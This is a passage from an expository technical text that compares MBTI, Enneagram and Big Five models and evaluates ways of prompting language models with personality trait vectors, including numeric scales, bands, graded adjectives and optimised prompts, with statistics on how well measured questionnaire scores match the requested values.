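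### How the MBTI lines up with the Big Five

If the MBTI's four preferences are dimensions, they can be compared with the Big Five directly. McCrae and Costa gave people both questionnaires. These are the main correlations among the men in their sample, with the share of variation that the two scales have in common:

| MBTI preference | Big Five trait | Correlation | Shared variation |
|---|---|---|---|
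| Extraversion | Extraversion | 0.74 | 55% |
| Intuition | Openness | 0.72 | 52% |
| Feeling | Agreeableness | 0.44 | 19% |
| Judging | Conscientiousness | 0.49 | 24% |

The first two rows can be used to roughly estimate Big Five scores from MBTI scores. If someone scores one standard deviation above average on MBTI introversion, the best linear estimate of their Big Five extraversion is 0.74 standard deviations below average, with a typical error of √(1 − 0.74²) ≈ 0.67 standard deviations. For estimating agreeableness from feeling, the typical error is 0.90, barely better than the error of 1 without the MBTI score.

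McCrae and Costa questioned what the judging scale measures, and Ferretti, Greenberg and Nnaemeka, writing for the website ClearerThinking, found that their own version of it was associated with three Big Five traits. A developer who represents judging as conscientiousness alone would lose part of its meaning.

No MBTI preference corresponds to neuroticism. A calm INTJ and an anxious INTJ have the same four letters, and even exact scores on the four axes would not distinguish them. This is a serious omission for steering a model, since a user would quickly notice whether an assistant is calm or anxious. Neuroticism also matters for describing people. Ferretti and colleagues used personality scores from 559 Americans to predict about 40 facts about their lives, such as exercise habits and the number of close friends. Leaving neuroticism out of the Big Five made the predictions 22% less accurate.

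### What cutting a scale in two costs

Someone who scores 0.51 on introversion, intuition, thinking and judging is an INTJ. Someone who scores 0.49 on all four is an ESFP, the opposite type, although the distance between them is only √(4 × 0.02²) = 0.04. Another INTJ who scores 0.95 on all four is 0.88 away from the first INTJ.

The general cost can be calculated. Let X be a normally distributed trait, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let Y be an outcome that has a correlation of r with X and rises with it in a straight line. Now replace X with a label D that is +1 above the median and −1 below it. The correlation becomes

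corr(D, Y) = r × E|X| = r × √(2/π) ≈ 0.80r

where E|X| is the average distance of a score from the mean. The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, so it falls to 2/π, or about 64%, of its earlier value. For example, a correlation of 0.50 falls to 0.40, and the explained variation from 25% to 16%.

Splitting people into two groups at a point other than the median loses more information. If the cutoff is one standard deviation above the mean, so that only 16% of people count as "high", the correlation falls to 66% of its value on the continuous scale, and the explained variation falls to 44%.

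In real data, Ferretti and colleagues found that continuous scores on their MBTI-style test predicted life outcomes substantially better than the type letters did. The Big Five was about twice as accurate as the letters, partly because it keeps continuous scores and partly because it includes neuroticism. The team wrote its own questions because the official MBTI is proprietary, so the gap may differ for the official test.

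If a developer building a trait vector knows only that a person is an introvert, they can represent that person by the average introvert's score. By the same mathematics, the typical error on a normally distributed scale is then √(1 − 2/π) ≈ 0.60 standard deviations. Using the population average instead gives an error of 1 standard deviation, so knowing the type reduces the error by only about 40%.

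Letters are also unstable. If two sittings of a test give normally distributed scores with a correlation of ρ, the proportion of people who fall on the same side of the median both times is

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

With ρ = 0.8, which is respectable for a questionnaire, about 80% of people keep the same letter on a given axis when they retake the test. If the four axes are independent, only 0.80⁴ ≈ 40% keep all four letters. The same problem arises with a language model that answers with some randomness. A model near the middle of the J/P axis could be typed as INTJ in one run and INTP in the next without any meaningful change in its behaviour.

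### What types do better

Types are easier to remember than lists of numbers, and people seem to like them. In a study of 236 people, Ferretti and colleagues found that participants felt better after reading an MBTI-style report on their personality than after reading a Big Five one. The researchers suspect the wording made the difference, since "Thinking" sounds kinder than "low agreeableness". This is a reason to use types in a product menu where customers choose a character, but it doesn't justify using them to measure personality.

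In MBTI theory, a type is also more than the sum of four separate effects, because the preferences interact. Introverts concentrate deeply, for example, but what they concentrate on depends on whether they prefer thinking or feeling. Hicks found only weak evidence of such interactions, and pointed out that they would not prove types exist, because continuous traits can interact too. A developer can also account for combinations in a trait vector by writing the prompt from the whole list of numbers instead of one number at a time.

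Types may have another advantage for language models. People have written a great deal online about what INTJs are like, and much less about a person with "extraversion 0.37", so a model trained on that text may have learned the INTJ stereotype in detail. The one-line prompts that Besta and colleagues wrote can work only if the model already associates something with a type's four letters. A type may therefore be a good prompt even if it is a poor theory of personality, although the model may reproduce a caricature.

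The argument for Enneagram types is that they describe motives. In Enneagram theory, Type 1 fears being bad and Type 3 fears being worthless. Both might work late every night and get the same conscientiousness score, but they would probably react differently to a mistake that nobody else noticed. Converting the types into Big Five scores removes this difference, however precise the scores are, so the developer would have to describe the motive in the prompt.

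There is little evidence for exactly nine Enneagram types, but the categories may still carry some information. In the ClearerThinking study, a person's Enneagram number predicted life outcomes better than their four MBTI-style letters, but substantially worse than the Big Five.

Some researchers have looked for types in Big Five data instead of starting from a theory. *A robust data-driven approach identifies four personality types across four large data sets* (Gerlach, Farb and colleagues, 2018) analysed questionnaires from more than 1.5 million people. The researchers fitted overlapping clusters to the scores, then kept only those where people were more densely concentrated than in shuffled data. Four clusters remained, which they named average, reserved, self-centred and role model. People in the role-model cluster were low in neuroticism and high in the other four traits.

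*Four personality types may be neither robust nor exhaustive*, a 2019 reply by Freudenstein and colleagues, questioned the result. Katahira and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution of Personality: Types or Skew?*, showed that skewed scores could produce such clusters without any separate groups. Even if the four clusters are real, they are crowded regions in a continuous space, with many people between them. A developer could use their centres as ready-made trait vectors, but would have no reason to exclude the values in between.

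### What a score of 0.7 refers to

Treating a trait as continuous doesn't settle what its numbers mean. Take "neuroticism 0.7", measured on a questionnaire with answers from 1 to 5. The human average calculated by Jiang and colleagues was 2.80. Suppose that people's scores are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 0.7, a figure invented for this example. The request then has at least three possible meanings:

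| Meaning of 0.7 | Score from 1 to 5 | People scoring lower |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the way up the scale | 3.80 | 92% |
| 0.7 standard deviations above average | 3.29 | 76% |
| Higher than 70% of people | 3.17 | 70% |

Under the first meaning, the model should be more neurotic than nine in ten people, and under the third it should be only moderately above average. If the developer means one and the tester assumes the other, the tester will measure an error of 0.63 points in a model that did exactly what the developer wanted.

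A raw score depends on the test's questions. Someone who agrees that they talk to people at parties may not agree that they are the life of the party, so a test made of milder statements gives the same person a higher extraversion score. Nobody knows, either, whether the difference in extraversion between scores of 2 and 3 is as large as the difference between 4 and 5.

Percentiles avoid some of this but require a comparison population. Ferretti and colleagues gave each participant the MBTI-style letter for which they scored above the sample's 50th percentile, so a person's type could change if different people took the test. A language model could be compared with adults in one country or with other models, and the same answers would get different percentiles. Equal percentile steps also cover larger differences in a trait near the ends of the scale. Under a normal distribution, the 50th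 and 60th percentiles are 0.25 standard deviations apart, while the 85th and 95th are 0.61 apart. Someone who raised the requested percentile in ten equal steps would therefore be requesting unequal changes in behaviour.

The 16Personalities scores in Besta and colleagues' experiments are even harder to interpret, because the researchers treated the website's scoring as a black box. A 70 for introversion could be a share of points or a position relative to other users. A share of the scale is the simplest measure for checking a request against a questionnaire, because anyone can calculate it from the answers. Claims such as "more anxious than most people" require a percentile.

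### Five factors in a model's use of trait words

Human data also don't show whether language models organise personality along the same dimensions. Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, tested this with a version of the analysis that produced the Big Five. They gave models such as Llama 3 personal stories and asked for one adjective describing each story's author. For each story, they recorded the log-probability the model assigned to each of 100 adjectives, such as "energetic" and "bashful". They put these values in a table X, with one row per story and one column per adjective, and adjusted it so that common words would not dominate.

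They then used singular value decomposition, which rewrites the table as

X = UΣVᵀ.

The columns of V show which adjectives go together, the columns of U show how strongly each story expresses each group, and the numbers in Σ show how important each group is. The five most important groups accounted for 74.3% of the variance, and Suh and colleagues matched them to extraversion, openness, agreeableness, neuroticism and conscientiousness, in that order.

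The result is weaker evidence for a natural five-factor structure than it may seem. GPT-4 wrote the stories under instructions to show particular Big Five traits, so the authors were designed to differ on those five traits. The adjectives came from a list that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg compiled to mark the same five factors. The 74.3% figure is also not enough by itself to establish that there are five factors, since a sixth would have raised the total.

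The experiment shows that one model can recognise the traits another was told to express. Using the factors alone, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 identified whether an author was meant to be high or low on a trait 79% of the time on average. GPT-4, when asked for the scores directly, was right 70% of the time. Llama was more accurate on extraversion (91%) than on conscientiousness (73%).

Later work has not removed the circularity. For example, *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* starts from the Big Five traits instead of discovering them. A fairer test would use stories by real people and adjectives chosen without the Big Five in mind.

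## Turning a trait vector into a prompt

A developer can put a trait vector into a prompt by turning its numbers into adjectives, since psychologists derived the Big Five from the adjectives people use to describe one another. The developer can also give the model the bare numbers or replace each number with a ready-made sentence. Each method is a version of G, the rule that turns a vector into a prompt. The methods differ mainly in how finely they divide a trait and how much they leave the model to infer.

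### Numbers in the prompt

The most direct method is to tell the model its scores. *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (Cho and Cheong, 2025) presents a template called Big5-Scaler, which has two sentences for each trait. For extraversion, the first sentence describes high scorers as "outgoing, enthusiastic", and fond of company. The second is "Your extraversion score is 30 out of 100", where the developer chooses the number. The template ends with an instruction to respond as an agent with this personality.

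The developer first picks the top of the scale, n, which can be 10, 25, 50 or 100, then multiplies each value in the vector by n and rounds to a whole number. Rounding shifts a value by at most 1/(2n), which is 0.05 for a scale of 10 and 0.005 for a scale of 100. Yet the scale of 10 gave the smallest error in six of the nine combinations of model and prompt type that Cho and Cheong tried, so rounding is probably not the main source of error. In their simulated conversations, the prompt stays at the start of each agent's memory and every new message goes after it, so the scores are part of the input for every reply.

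Big5-Scaler comes in three versions. The "simple" prompt covers the five broad traits, as above. The "specific" prompt covers 30 facets, the narrower traits that make up the broad ones. Extraversion, for example, has six: warmth, gregariousness, assertiveness, activity, excitement-seeking and positive emotions. Each facet gets its own description and score. The "simspec" prompt includes the five broad traits and the facets.

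A five-number vector contains no facet scores. The easiest solution is to copy each trait's value to its six facets, so that an extraversion of 0.3 appears as "30 out of 100" six times. This gives the model a longer description but no new information about the requested personality. A developer who has facet scores could set warmth at 80 and gregariousness at 20 to describe a friendly agent that dislikes crowds, which a single extraversion score cannot represent.

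A longer description is also more likely to describe the wrong thing somewhere, and no choice of number can correct that. In their overview of the facets, Cho and Cheong define straightforwardness as being direct and honest, but their prompt describes people high in it as "accepting of others' mistakes or shortcomings", which is closer to forgiveness. A developer who sets this facet to 90 hoping for a frank assistant may get a lenient one. Similarly, the overview defines impulsiveness as difficulty controlling urges, but the prompt describes rapidly changing moods.

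The template also describes only the high end of each trait, so a model given a neuroticism score of 10 out of 100 has to infer what a low score looks like. This is fairly easy for neuroticism, because the opposite of moody is calm, but harder for openness, because someone who is not "imaginative, curious, and creative" could be practical, conventional or dull.

### Bands with set sentences

Njifenjou, Sucal and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Trait-based Personality Simulation in Conversational LLM Agents*, put the low end into words as well. They built a customer service agent for a French telecoms company and divided each trait into three bands. Values below 0.34 are "low", values from 0.34 up to but not including 0.67 are "moderate", and the rest are "high". For each trait and band they wrote a set description, 15 in all. The prompt has one entry per trait, with the band, the exact value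 and the description. For an extraversion of 0.3, it begins:

> Extraversion is low (0.3): Quiet, withdrawn, and struggles to engage with customers.

The formula for the whole prompt is

P(V, C) = i₀ ‖ f(V) ‖ C ‖ i_gen

where ‖ means joining two pieces of text with a line break. V is the trait vector, and f turns it into the five entries. The opening instructions, i₀, give the agent its job and explain that 0 is very low and 1 is very high. C is a list of invented facts about the agent, such as a love of basketball. The last part, i_gen, asks for a short reply in character, and the conversation so far comes after it. The instructions are in English, although the agent must always answer in French.

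The descriptions can be concrete because they were written for one job. A highly conscientious agent, for example, is described as making sure to deal with every issue thoroughly and promptly, which is clearer guidance on a support call than a conscientiousness score of 90. But a developer building a tutor or a game character would have to write 15 new descriptions.

Several descriptions also cover more than one trait. The highly open agent is creative but "often without a structured approach", and the highly extraverted one chats too long to solve the problem efficiently. Both sound like low conscientiousness. Njifenjou and colleagues' "good" profile, (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) in OCEAN order, combines these descriptions with an instruction to be organised and reliable. In a sample conversation with this profile, the agent told a customer that it was a bit overwhelmed by the details. The human evaluator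 rated its conscientiousness at 0.5 instead of the requested 1, and gave it the requested value on the other four traits. One conversation is weak evidence, but this is the error one would expect from the wording.

Some middle descriptions also don't fall halfway between the low and high ones. Low conscientiousness describes a disorganised agent and high conscientiousness an organised one, but a moderately conscientious agent follows the rules carefully and is so inflexible that customers have a poor experience. If a developer raises conscientiousness from 0.3 to 0.5 and then to 0.7, the prompt adds inflexibility at 0.5 and drops it at 0.7.

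The sharp boundaries also cause a problem because a change of 0.01 in a trait can replace the whole description. An agent with an extraversion of 0.33 is described as quiet and withdrawn, but every agent from 0.34 to 0.66 gets the same description, as sociable and good at communicating. Even rounding can change the description. The average person's agreeableness, 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, becomes 0.665 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is "moderate". A developer who first rounds it to 0.67 gets "high", and an agent that is "deeply empathetic".

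The exact value beside the band could soften these jumps, since the prompts for 0.34 and 0.66 still contain different numbers, but whether it does is unknown. Njifenjou and colleagues tested only three vectors: the "good" profile, its opposite, and (0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4), which is in the moderate band on every trait. They did not compare two vectors from the same bands, so their results cannot show whether the number affects the model's behaviour when the prompt also includes a full description.

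### Adjectives with qualifiers

The nine graded levels that Serapio-García and colleagues introduced depend on a list of 104 adjectives, arranged in 52 pairs of opposites such as silent and talkative. They started from a list by Lewis Goldberg, and a specialist in psychological testing added adjectives for facets it did not cover. A qualifier in front of the adjective sets the level:

| Level | Wording for one pair | Value from 0 to 1 |
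|---|---|---|
| 1 | extremely silent | 0 |
| 2 | very silent | 0.125 |
| 3 | silent | 0.25 |
| 4 | a bit silent | 0.375 |
| 5 | neither silent nor talkative | 0.5 |
| 6 | a bit talkative | 0.625 |
| 7 | talkative | 0.75 |
| 8 | very talkative | 0.875 |
| 9 | extremely talkative | 1 |

The last column is not part of the original method, which starts from levels instead of values between 0 and 1. It spaces the levels evenly, which is the simplest way to connect them to a trait vector, and a developer can then use the nearest level:

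level = 1 + round(8v)

where v is the requested value. With this rule, a conscientiousness of 0.9 becomes level 8, "very organised". Another reasonable rule is to cut the scale into nine equal bands. That would put 0.9 in the top band and make the agent "extremely organised". Only a test on the model in question could show which rule comes closer to the request.

The prompt uses several adjectives for each trait, all with the same qualifier. At level 4, the sample prompt for extraversion describes someone who is a bit introverted, a bit silent and a bit timid, along with four similar phrases. One adjective could mislead, since a silent person might be shy or angry, but the adjectives together describe introversion fairly clearly. The description is in the first person and follows a few everyday facts about an invented person, such as a fondness for gardening or photography. Serapio-García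 and colleagues combined 50 sets of such facts with nine levels of each of five traits, which gave 2,250 prompts. They could then check that a change in the model's scores did not depend on one invented person.

Some of the pairs would have side effects. The list for openness includes the pairs intelligent and unintelligent, and socially progressive and socially conservative. A developer who wants a less adventurous assistant probably doesn't want a less intelligent one, or one with different politics. The list for extraversion includes friendly and cheerful, which overlap with agreeableness and low neuroticism, although the sample prompts leave these two out. A developer can easily drop awkward pairs without changing the rest of the method.

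A smaller version in *LMLPA* (2024) has five levels, from "very" through "a bit" to "neither", and ten pairs of adjectives per trait. The template's "positive" adjectives for extraversion describe an extravert, but those for neuroticism include calm, relaxed and stable, so a prompt that uses "very" and a positive adjective for every trait asks for high extraversion and low neuroticism. To request a neuroticism of v, the developer has to use the level for 1 − v.

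Even spacing assumes that each qualifier changes the model's behaviour by about the same amount. Dai, Shie and colleagues (2025), in *Profile-LLM*, tried something close to a test of this. They told Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, that it was an assistant with a certain trait, and put "a bit", nothing or "very" before the trait's name. The model then chose what to do in a series of everyday situations. These are the shares of its choices that fitted the trait:

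| Trait | No personality prompt | "a bit" | No qualifier | "very" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.183 | 0.719 | 0.784 | 0.898 |
| Neuroticism | 0.324 | 0.860 | 0.939 | 0.973 |
| Agreeableness | 0.666 | 0.851 | 0.873 | 0.874 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.810 | 0.910 | 0.935 | 0.906 |
| Openness | 0.391 | 0.559 | 0.479 | 0.554 |

Most of the change comes from mentioning the trait at all. For neuroticism, "a bit" raises the score by 0.536, which is 83% of the total rise of 0.649. Dai and colleagues conclude that the model adjusts its personality to the qualifier. That holds for the first three traits in the table, though barely for agreeableness. Conscientiousness and openness are exceptions, because "very" scored lower than "a bit" for both.

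The test may understate the effect of qualifiers. It scores each answer only as fitting the trait or not, so a mildly anxious choice and a panicked one count the same. The wording was also unnatural, as in "an assistant with a bit extraversion". Still, a developer should not assume that "a bit" gives a quarter of the effect of "extremely".

### One vector in three prompts

The calm, orderly and rather quiet assistant from the first section has the trait vector (0.5, 0.9, 0.3, 0.7, 0.1). The table shows this vector as numbers out of 100, as bands, and as adjectives for the nearest of the nine levels. It shortens the band descriptions and gives only one pair of adjectives per trait.

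| Trait | Value | Number | Band | Adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.5 | 50 out of 100 | moderate: open-minded and curious | neither uncreative nor creative |
| Conscientiousness | 0.9 | 90 out of 100 | high: organised and reliable | very organised |
| Extraversion | 0.3 | 30 out of 100 | low: quiet and withdrawn | silent |
| Agreeableness | 0.7 | 70 out of 100 | high: friendly and deeply empathetic | kind |
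| Neuroticism | 0.1 | 10 out of 100 | low: calm under pressure | very relaxed |

The three prompts describe noticeably different assistants. In the band version, agreeableness is as strong as conscientiousness, because 0.7 and 0.9 are both "high". The developer wanted a rather quiet assistant but got a withdrawn one that struggles to engage with customers. The middle of the openness scale is "open-minded and curious" in one prompt and neither creative nor uncreative in another.

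Small changes to the vector also affect the number, the adjectives and the band description differently. If the developer lowers agreeableness from 0.7 to 0.6, the number becomes 60 and "kind" becomes "a bit kind". The band changes from high to moderate, so the agent is no longer deeply empathetic and can become flustered by demanding customers. If the developer then lowers agreeableness to 0.4, "a bit kind" becomes "a bit unkind", but the band description stays the same.

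### Counting the possible profiles

A method that sets five traits independently, with k levels for each, can produce k⁵ different profiles. In the table, the largest rounding error is the furthest a requested value can be from the value its level represents, which for the bands is the midpoint.

| Method | Levels per trait | Profiles | Largest rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three bands, words only | 3 | 3⁵ = 243 | 0.17 |
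| Five adjective levels | 5 | 5⁵ = 3,125 | 0.125 |
| Nine adjective levels | 9 | 9⁵ = 59,049 | 0.0625 |
| Whole numbers from 0 to 10 | 11 | 11⁵ = 161,051 | 0.05 |
| Whole numbers from 0 to 100 | 101 | 101⁵ ≈ 10¹⁰ | 0.005 |

A scale of 10 is hardly finer than the nine adjective levels, but a scale of 100 can represent about 178,000 times as many profiles as the adjectives can.

These are counts of different prompts, and a model may not behave differently under each one. If a test can tell two agents apart only when their scores differ by at least 0.1, it can distinguish at most 11 levels per trait and 161,051 profiles, whatever scale the prompt uses. The specific version of Big5-Scaler, with 30 facets and 101 values for each, can produce about 10⁶⁰ prompts, which is far more than the number of personalities we would expect a model to have.

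Experiments have covered only a tiny part of this range. Njifenjou and colleagues used three of the 243 band combinations. When Serapio-García and colleagues set all five traits together, they used only the lowest and highest levels, which gives 2⁵ = 32 of the 59,049 profiles. Cho and Cheong drew 50 random vectors for each combination of model, prompt type and scale. These vectors sample the space better because they include intermediate values on several traits at once, but they still cover a minute fraction of it. Confidence in the untested profiles depends on assuming that a model's behaviour changes smoothly between the tested ones.

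### What the model has to guess

A number can express any trait level, but it doesn't specify what behaviour that level corresponds to. Big5-Scaler's prompts don't specify whether an agreeableness of 67 out of 100 is a share of the questionnaire's scale, which would be average, or a percentile, which would be clearly above average. The model's interpretation may also be influenced by other uses of such numbers in its training text, where 50 out of 100 might be a neutral opinion, an average result or a failed exam.

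A model learns more about trait words than trait scores from its training text, because people describe someone as "very talkative" far more often than as having an extraversion of 88. But words divide a trait into coarse steps. English has no common expression halfway between "talkative" and "very talkative", and a writer who invents one, such as "fairly to very talkative", can't be sure that the model will interpret it as the midpoint.

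Words also have connotations that the developer didn't choose. "Silent" is harsher than "talkative", so the two ends of the scale may not be equally far from the middle. Numbers don't always remove this problem. Big5-Scaler puts the number after a verbal description of a high scorer, so the choice of words still matters. Soft prompts use neither words nor digits, but people can't read them.

### A number with a key

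A prompt can also contain a number and a key that explains it. *SAC* (Specific Attribute Control; Chittem, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) does this with five levels and the 16 traits of Raymond Cattell's 16 Personality Factors (16PF). These traits are narrower than the Big Five and include warmth, dutifulness, distrust and reserve.

The prompt names and defines a trait, sets its level from 1 to 5, and lists adjectives for all five levels. The adjective method gives the model only the wording for the level it should show. For warmth, level 1 describes a "mildly warm" agent that cares in a reserved way, level 3 describes a friendly agent that pays attention and offers real support, and level 5 describes an extremely warm agent that offers an overwhelming amount of support.

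The prompt also describes intensity as a combination of five aspects: how often the agent shows the trait (frequency), how much thought and feeling goes into it (depth), how readily a situation brings it out (threshold), how hard the agent tries (effort), and how ready it is to act (willingness). A developer sets a single level for all five. Chittem and colleagues also use these aspects to write their test questions, such as "How often do you cheer people up?"

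Splitting intensity this way is useful because "warmth 0.7" does not specify what should increase. One agent could say something kind in every message, while another could do so rarely but with great feeling. SAC as published cannot distinguish between them. If a developer could set each aspect separately, the two agents would get different prompts, and one trait would have 5⁵ = 3,125 settings instead of five.

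Its scale also starts at "mildly warm" (level 1) and has no levels for coldness, whereas the nine adjective levels for agreeableness run from extremely unkind to extremely kind. Converting a warmth of 0 into level 1 would turn a request for a cold agent into one for a mildly warm agent.

However, when Chittem and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, most traits scored well below baseline at level 1, so the models did not seem to treat that level as mild warmth. They may have given more weight to the number than to the adjectives, or they may have just copied the number. The prompt contains an instruction to operate at level 1, followed by a question answered on a scale from 1 to 5, so a model that repeats the requested number looks perfectly steered. A test with lettered answers in a shuffled order, or with free writing, would help to separate these explanations.

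Setting all 16 traits at once would allow 5¹⁶, or about 150 billion, profiles. Chittem and colleagues instead set one trait at a time and used only levels 1, 3 and 5, which makes 48 settings. They measured all 16 traits in each setting, using 11,520 questions per model. The prompt warns the model that changing one trait may affect others, so the related changes they found may partly reflect this warning.

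### Descriptions of types

A developer who starts from a personality type instead of a vector can write the prompt without numerical scores. Besta and colleagues tried three styles of prompt for the 16 Myers-Briggs (MBTI) types. The shortest is a tag such as "Respond from an ISFP perspective". A longer one refers explicitly to MBTI theory and includes a summary that a language model wrote from the founding literature. The longest describes the type in detail without giving its four letters.

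The long profile for ESTJ begins by describing a practical, matter-of-fact person who values tradition and loyalty. Separate paragraphs then cover how this person communicates, leads, solves problems, treats other people and copes with stress. One line reads "You communicate in a direct and straightforward manner." Besta and colleagues left out the four-letter type label so that the model would draw on its general knowledge of human behaviour, and not only on texts about psychology. However, they left at least one clue in the ENTJ profile, which begins by saying that the model is known as "the Commander", the 16Personalities website's nickname for that type. A model whose training data covered the site could identify the type from that first sentence.

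Long profiles include many details that the four numbers in a trait vector don't specify, such as how an ESTJ agent should run a household. These details may make the character more vivid and consistent, but they also make it hard to adjust. A developer who wants a slightly less judging agent has no single number or adverb to change and would have to rewrite sentences throughout the profile. Agents with judging scores of 0.55 and 0.95 also get the same profile.

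To check the result with a personality test, Besta and colleagues added four sample answers to the prompt, one for each MBTI axis. The sample answer for an introvert is to disagree with a statement about enjoying spontaneous get-togethers, and the test includes similar items, such as one about networking with strangers. The samples help the model answer in the right format, but they also show it which way to answer, so the score measures the combined effect of the description and the samples. Mistakes in the samples can also matter. The INTJ prompt with the "feeling personality" answer is headed INFJ, so one of the two labels is probably a mistake.

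### Searching for a prompt

All of these methods use text that someone wrote before seeing how the model would respond. Dai and colleagues let a language model write the prompt and improve it by trial and error. Their method, Profile-LLM, works on one trait at a time:

1. A language model, called the optimiser, writes eight candidate prompts that might bring out the trait.
2. The target model answers questions about everyday situations under each candidate. Every question has four options, two typical of people high in the trait and two typical of people low in it.
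3. The program calculates how often the target model picks a high option and picks one again when the question has different wording.
4. The optimiser sees the best three prompts so far, with their scores, and writes eight new ones.

For openness, extraversion and neuroticism, Dai and colleagues repeated this for 25 steps, which produced 200 prompts per trait. Scores for conscientiousness and agreeableness stopped improving early, so they ended those searches after 15 steps. They used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, as both optimiser and target. The search helped most with neuroticism, where the final prompt scored 0.870, compared with 0.434 for the better of two existing prompts.

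The search looks for the prompt with the highest possible score, but a trait vector usually specifies a different score, such as an extraversion of 0.3. Dai and colleagues suggest stopping the search early to get a weaker trait. This seems workable for the three traits whose scores climbed steadily, but much less so for conscientiousness and agreeableness, which rose quickly and then levelled off. It would be more direct to keep the prompts whose measured scores are closest to the requested vector, but every new vector would then need its own search. At 200 prompts per search, covering just the 243 band combinations would require writing and testing 48,600 prompts, while a template turns any vector into a prompt immediately.

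Stopping early changes the subject of the prompt as well as the strength of the trait, because the optimiser writes its prompts as stories about a person. In the search for openness, the prompt from step 6 was about someone who discovers a hidden community garden. By step 16 the story was about a street art festival, and by step 24 the narrator was leading a mural project in an Indian village. A developer who used the step 6 prompt to make an assistant moderately open might also make it keep mentioning gardening.

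## How closely questionnaire scores match the requested values

A model's questionnaire scores can rise with every increase in the requested trait and still miss almost every requested value. Suppose a developer requests extraversion at 10, 50 and 90 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the scores come out as 38, 50 and 62. The scores are in the right order, but a developer who wanted a nearly silent assistant would get a mildly reserved one. Most published results describe the order, but a developer who requests 30 out of 100 presumably wants a score close to 30.

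### Order and accuracy

Monotonicity means that a higher requested level gives a higher measured level. Researchers usually report it as a correlation. With requests x₁ to xₙ and measured scores y₁ to yₙ, Pearson's correlation is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / (n σₓ σᵧ)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages and σₓ and σᵧ the standard deviations. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, uses the same formula after replacing every value with its rank, so it depends only on the order.

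Recovery error is the typical distance between request and score, reported as root mean squared error:

RMSE = √( Σ(yᵢ − xᵢ)² / n )

Shrinking all the scores by the same factor, or adding ten points to each, leaves both correlations unchanged but can make the recovery error much larger. When the requested score is x, the model in the opening example scores 50 + 0.3(x − 50), so its error is 0.7 times the distance between x and 50. If the requests are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the root-mean-square distance is 100/√12 ≈ 28.9. The RMSE is therefore 0.7 × 28.9 ≈ 20.2 points, although the correlation is 1.

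| Score for a request x | Spearman | Pearson | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 + 0.3(x − 50) | 1 | 1 | 20.2 |
| x³ / 10,000 | 1 | 0.92 | 27.6 |
| always 50 | undefined | undefined | 28.9 |
| a random value from 0 to 100 | 0 | 0 | 40.8 |

The score of the model in the third row barely changes until the requested value is high, and is 12.5 when the request is 50. Its rank correlation is perfect, but its error is close to that of a model that always scores 50. That constant model is a useful benchmark, because a steering method whose error is no lower has not recovered the requested values in any practical sense.

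The two measures are connected by an identity:

RMSE² = (ȳ − x̄)² + (σᵧ − σₓ)² + 2σₓσᵧ(1 − r)

The difference in averages shows whether a model scores too high or too low overall, and the difference in standard deviations shows whether it uses too little or too much of the scale. Only the last term depends on the correlation. If the averages and standard deviations match, a correlation of 0.95 gives an error of about 9 points, and a correlation of 0.5 gives an error of 28.9 points, the same as always scoring 50.

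A model's scores may be pulled towards its baseline profile instead of towards 50. If x is the requested score, b the baseline and w the strength of the pull, the resulting score is (1 − w)x + wb. GPT-3.5's baseline extraversion, 4.00 on the 1-to-5 scale, is 75 out of 100. With w = 0.3, a request for 30 would produce a score of 43.5, and the RMSE over all requests would be 0.3 × √(25² + 28.9²) ≈ 11.5 points. With a baseline of 50, the RMSE would be 8.7. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), modern models consistently score high on openness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism. The pull would therefore cause the largest errors in requests for conventional, unfriendly or anxious characters.

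### One trait at nine levels

The most thorough evidence on whether scores rise with each requested level comes from Serapio-García and colleagues, who used nine adjective levels. They gave each model the 300-item IPIP-NEO inventory under each of 2,250 prompts, for a total of 675,000 answers per model. Each prompt described only one trait, which gives 450 scores per model for each steered trait.

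In the team's oldest results, for Google's now dated Flan-PaLM models, every rank correlation between the requested level and the score was at least 0.92. The version published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, covers 18 models, 12 of which the team steered. Eleven of those 12 had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80. The exception, Meta's small Llama 2-Chat 7B, averaged about 0.75.

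The correlations look much less impressive beside the scores at the two ends of the scale. These are five examples, with the median score when the prompt requested the lowest and the highest level:

| Model and trait | Rank correlation | Lowest level | Highest level | Difference (maximum 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, extraversion | 0.98 | 1.02 | 4.90 | 3.88 |
| GPT-4o mini, openness | 0.97 | 1.10 | 3.38 | 2.28 |
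| Flan-PaLM 8B, openness | 0.93 | 2.34 | 3.88 | 1.54 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, extraversion | 0.80 | 2.32 | 3.10 | 0.78 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B, neuroticism | 0.72 | 2.97 | 3.50 | 0.53 |

GPT-4o mini is the clearest case of scores that follow the requested order but miss the requested values. Under a prompt describing someone extremely imaginative, extremely curious and extremely creative, its median openness was 3.38, slightly below the human average of 3.44 that Jiang and colleagues calculated with a shorter inventory. If "extremely" means the end of the scale, that score was 1.62 points too low, or about 40% of the scale's range. At the low end, the score was off by only 0.10. Scores rose in almost perfect order between the two ends, so the correlation was 0.97, about the same as for GPT-4o, whose openness reached 4.42.

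Rank correlation also does not capture most of the benefit of a larger model. The average distance between the lowest and highest levels was 2.01 points in Flan-PaLM 8B and 3.67 in Flan-PaLM 540B, but their average correlations across the five traits were almost the same, at 0.94 and 0.96.

Serapio-García and colleagues had good reason not to report a recovery error, because they requested trait levels in words, which have an order but no numerical values. If a developer spaces the nine levels evenly from 0 to 1, part of any measured error may come from that spacing rather than from the model.

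### Requests written as numbers

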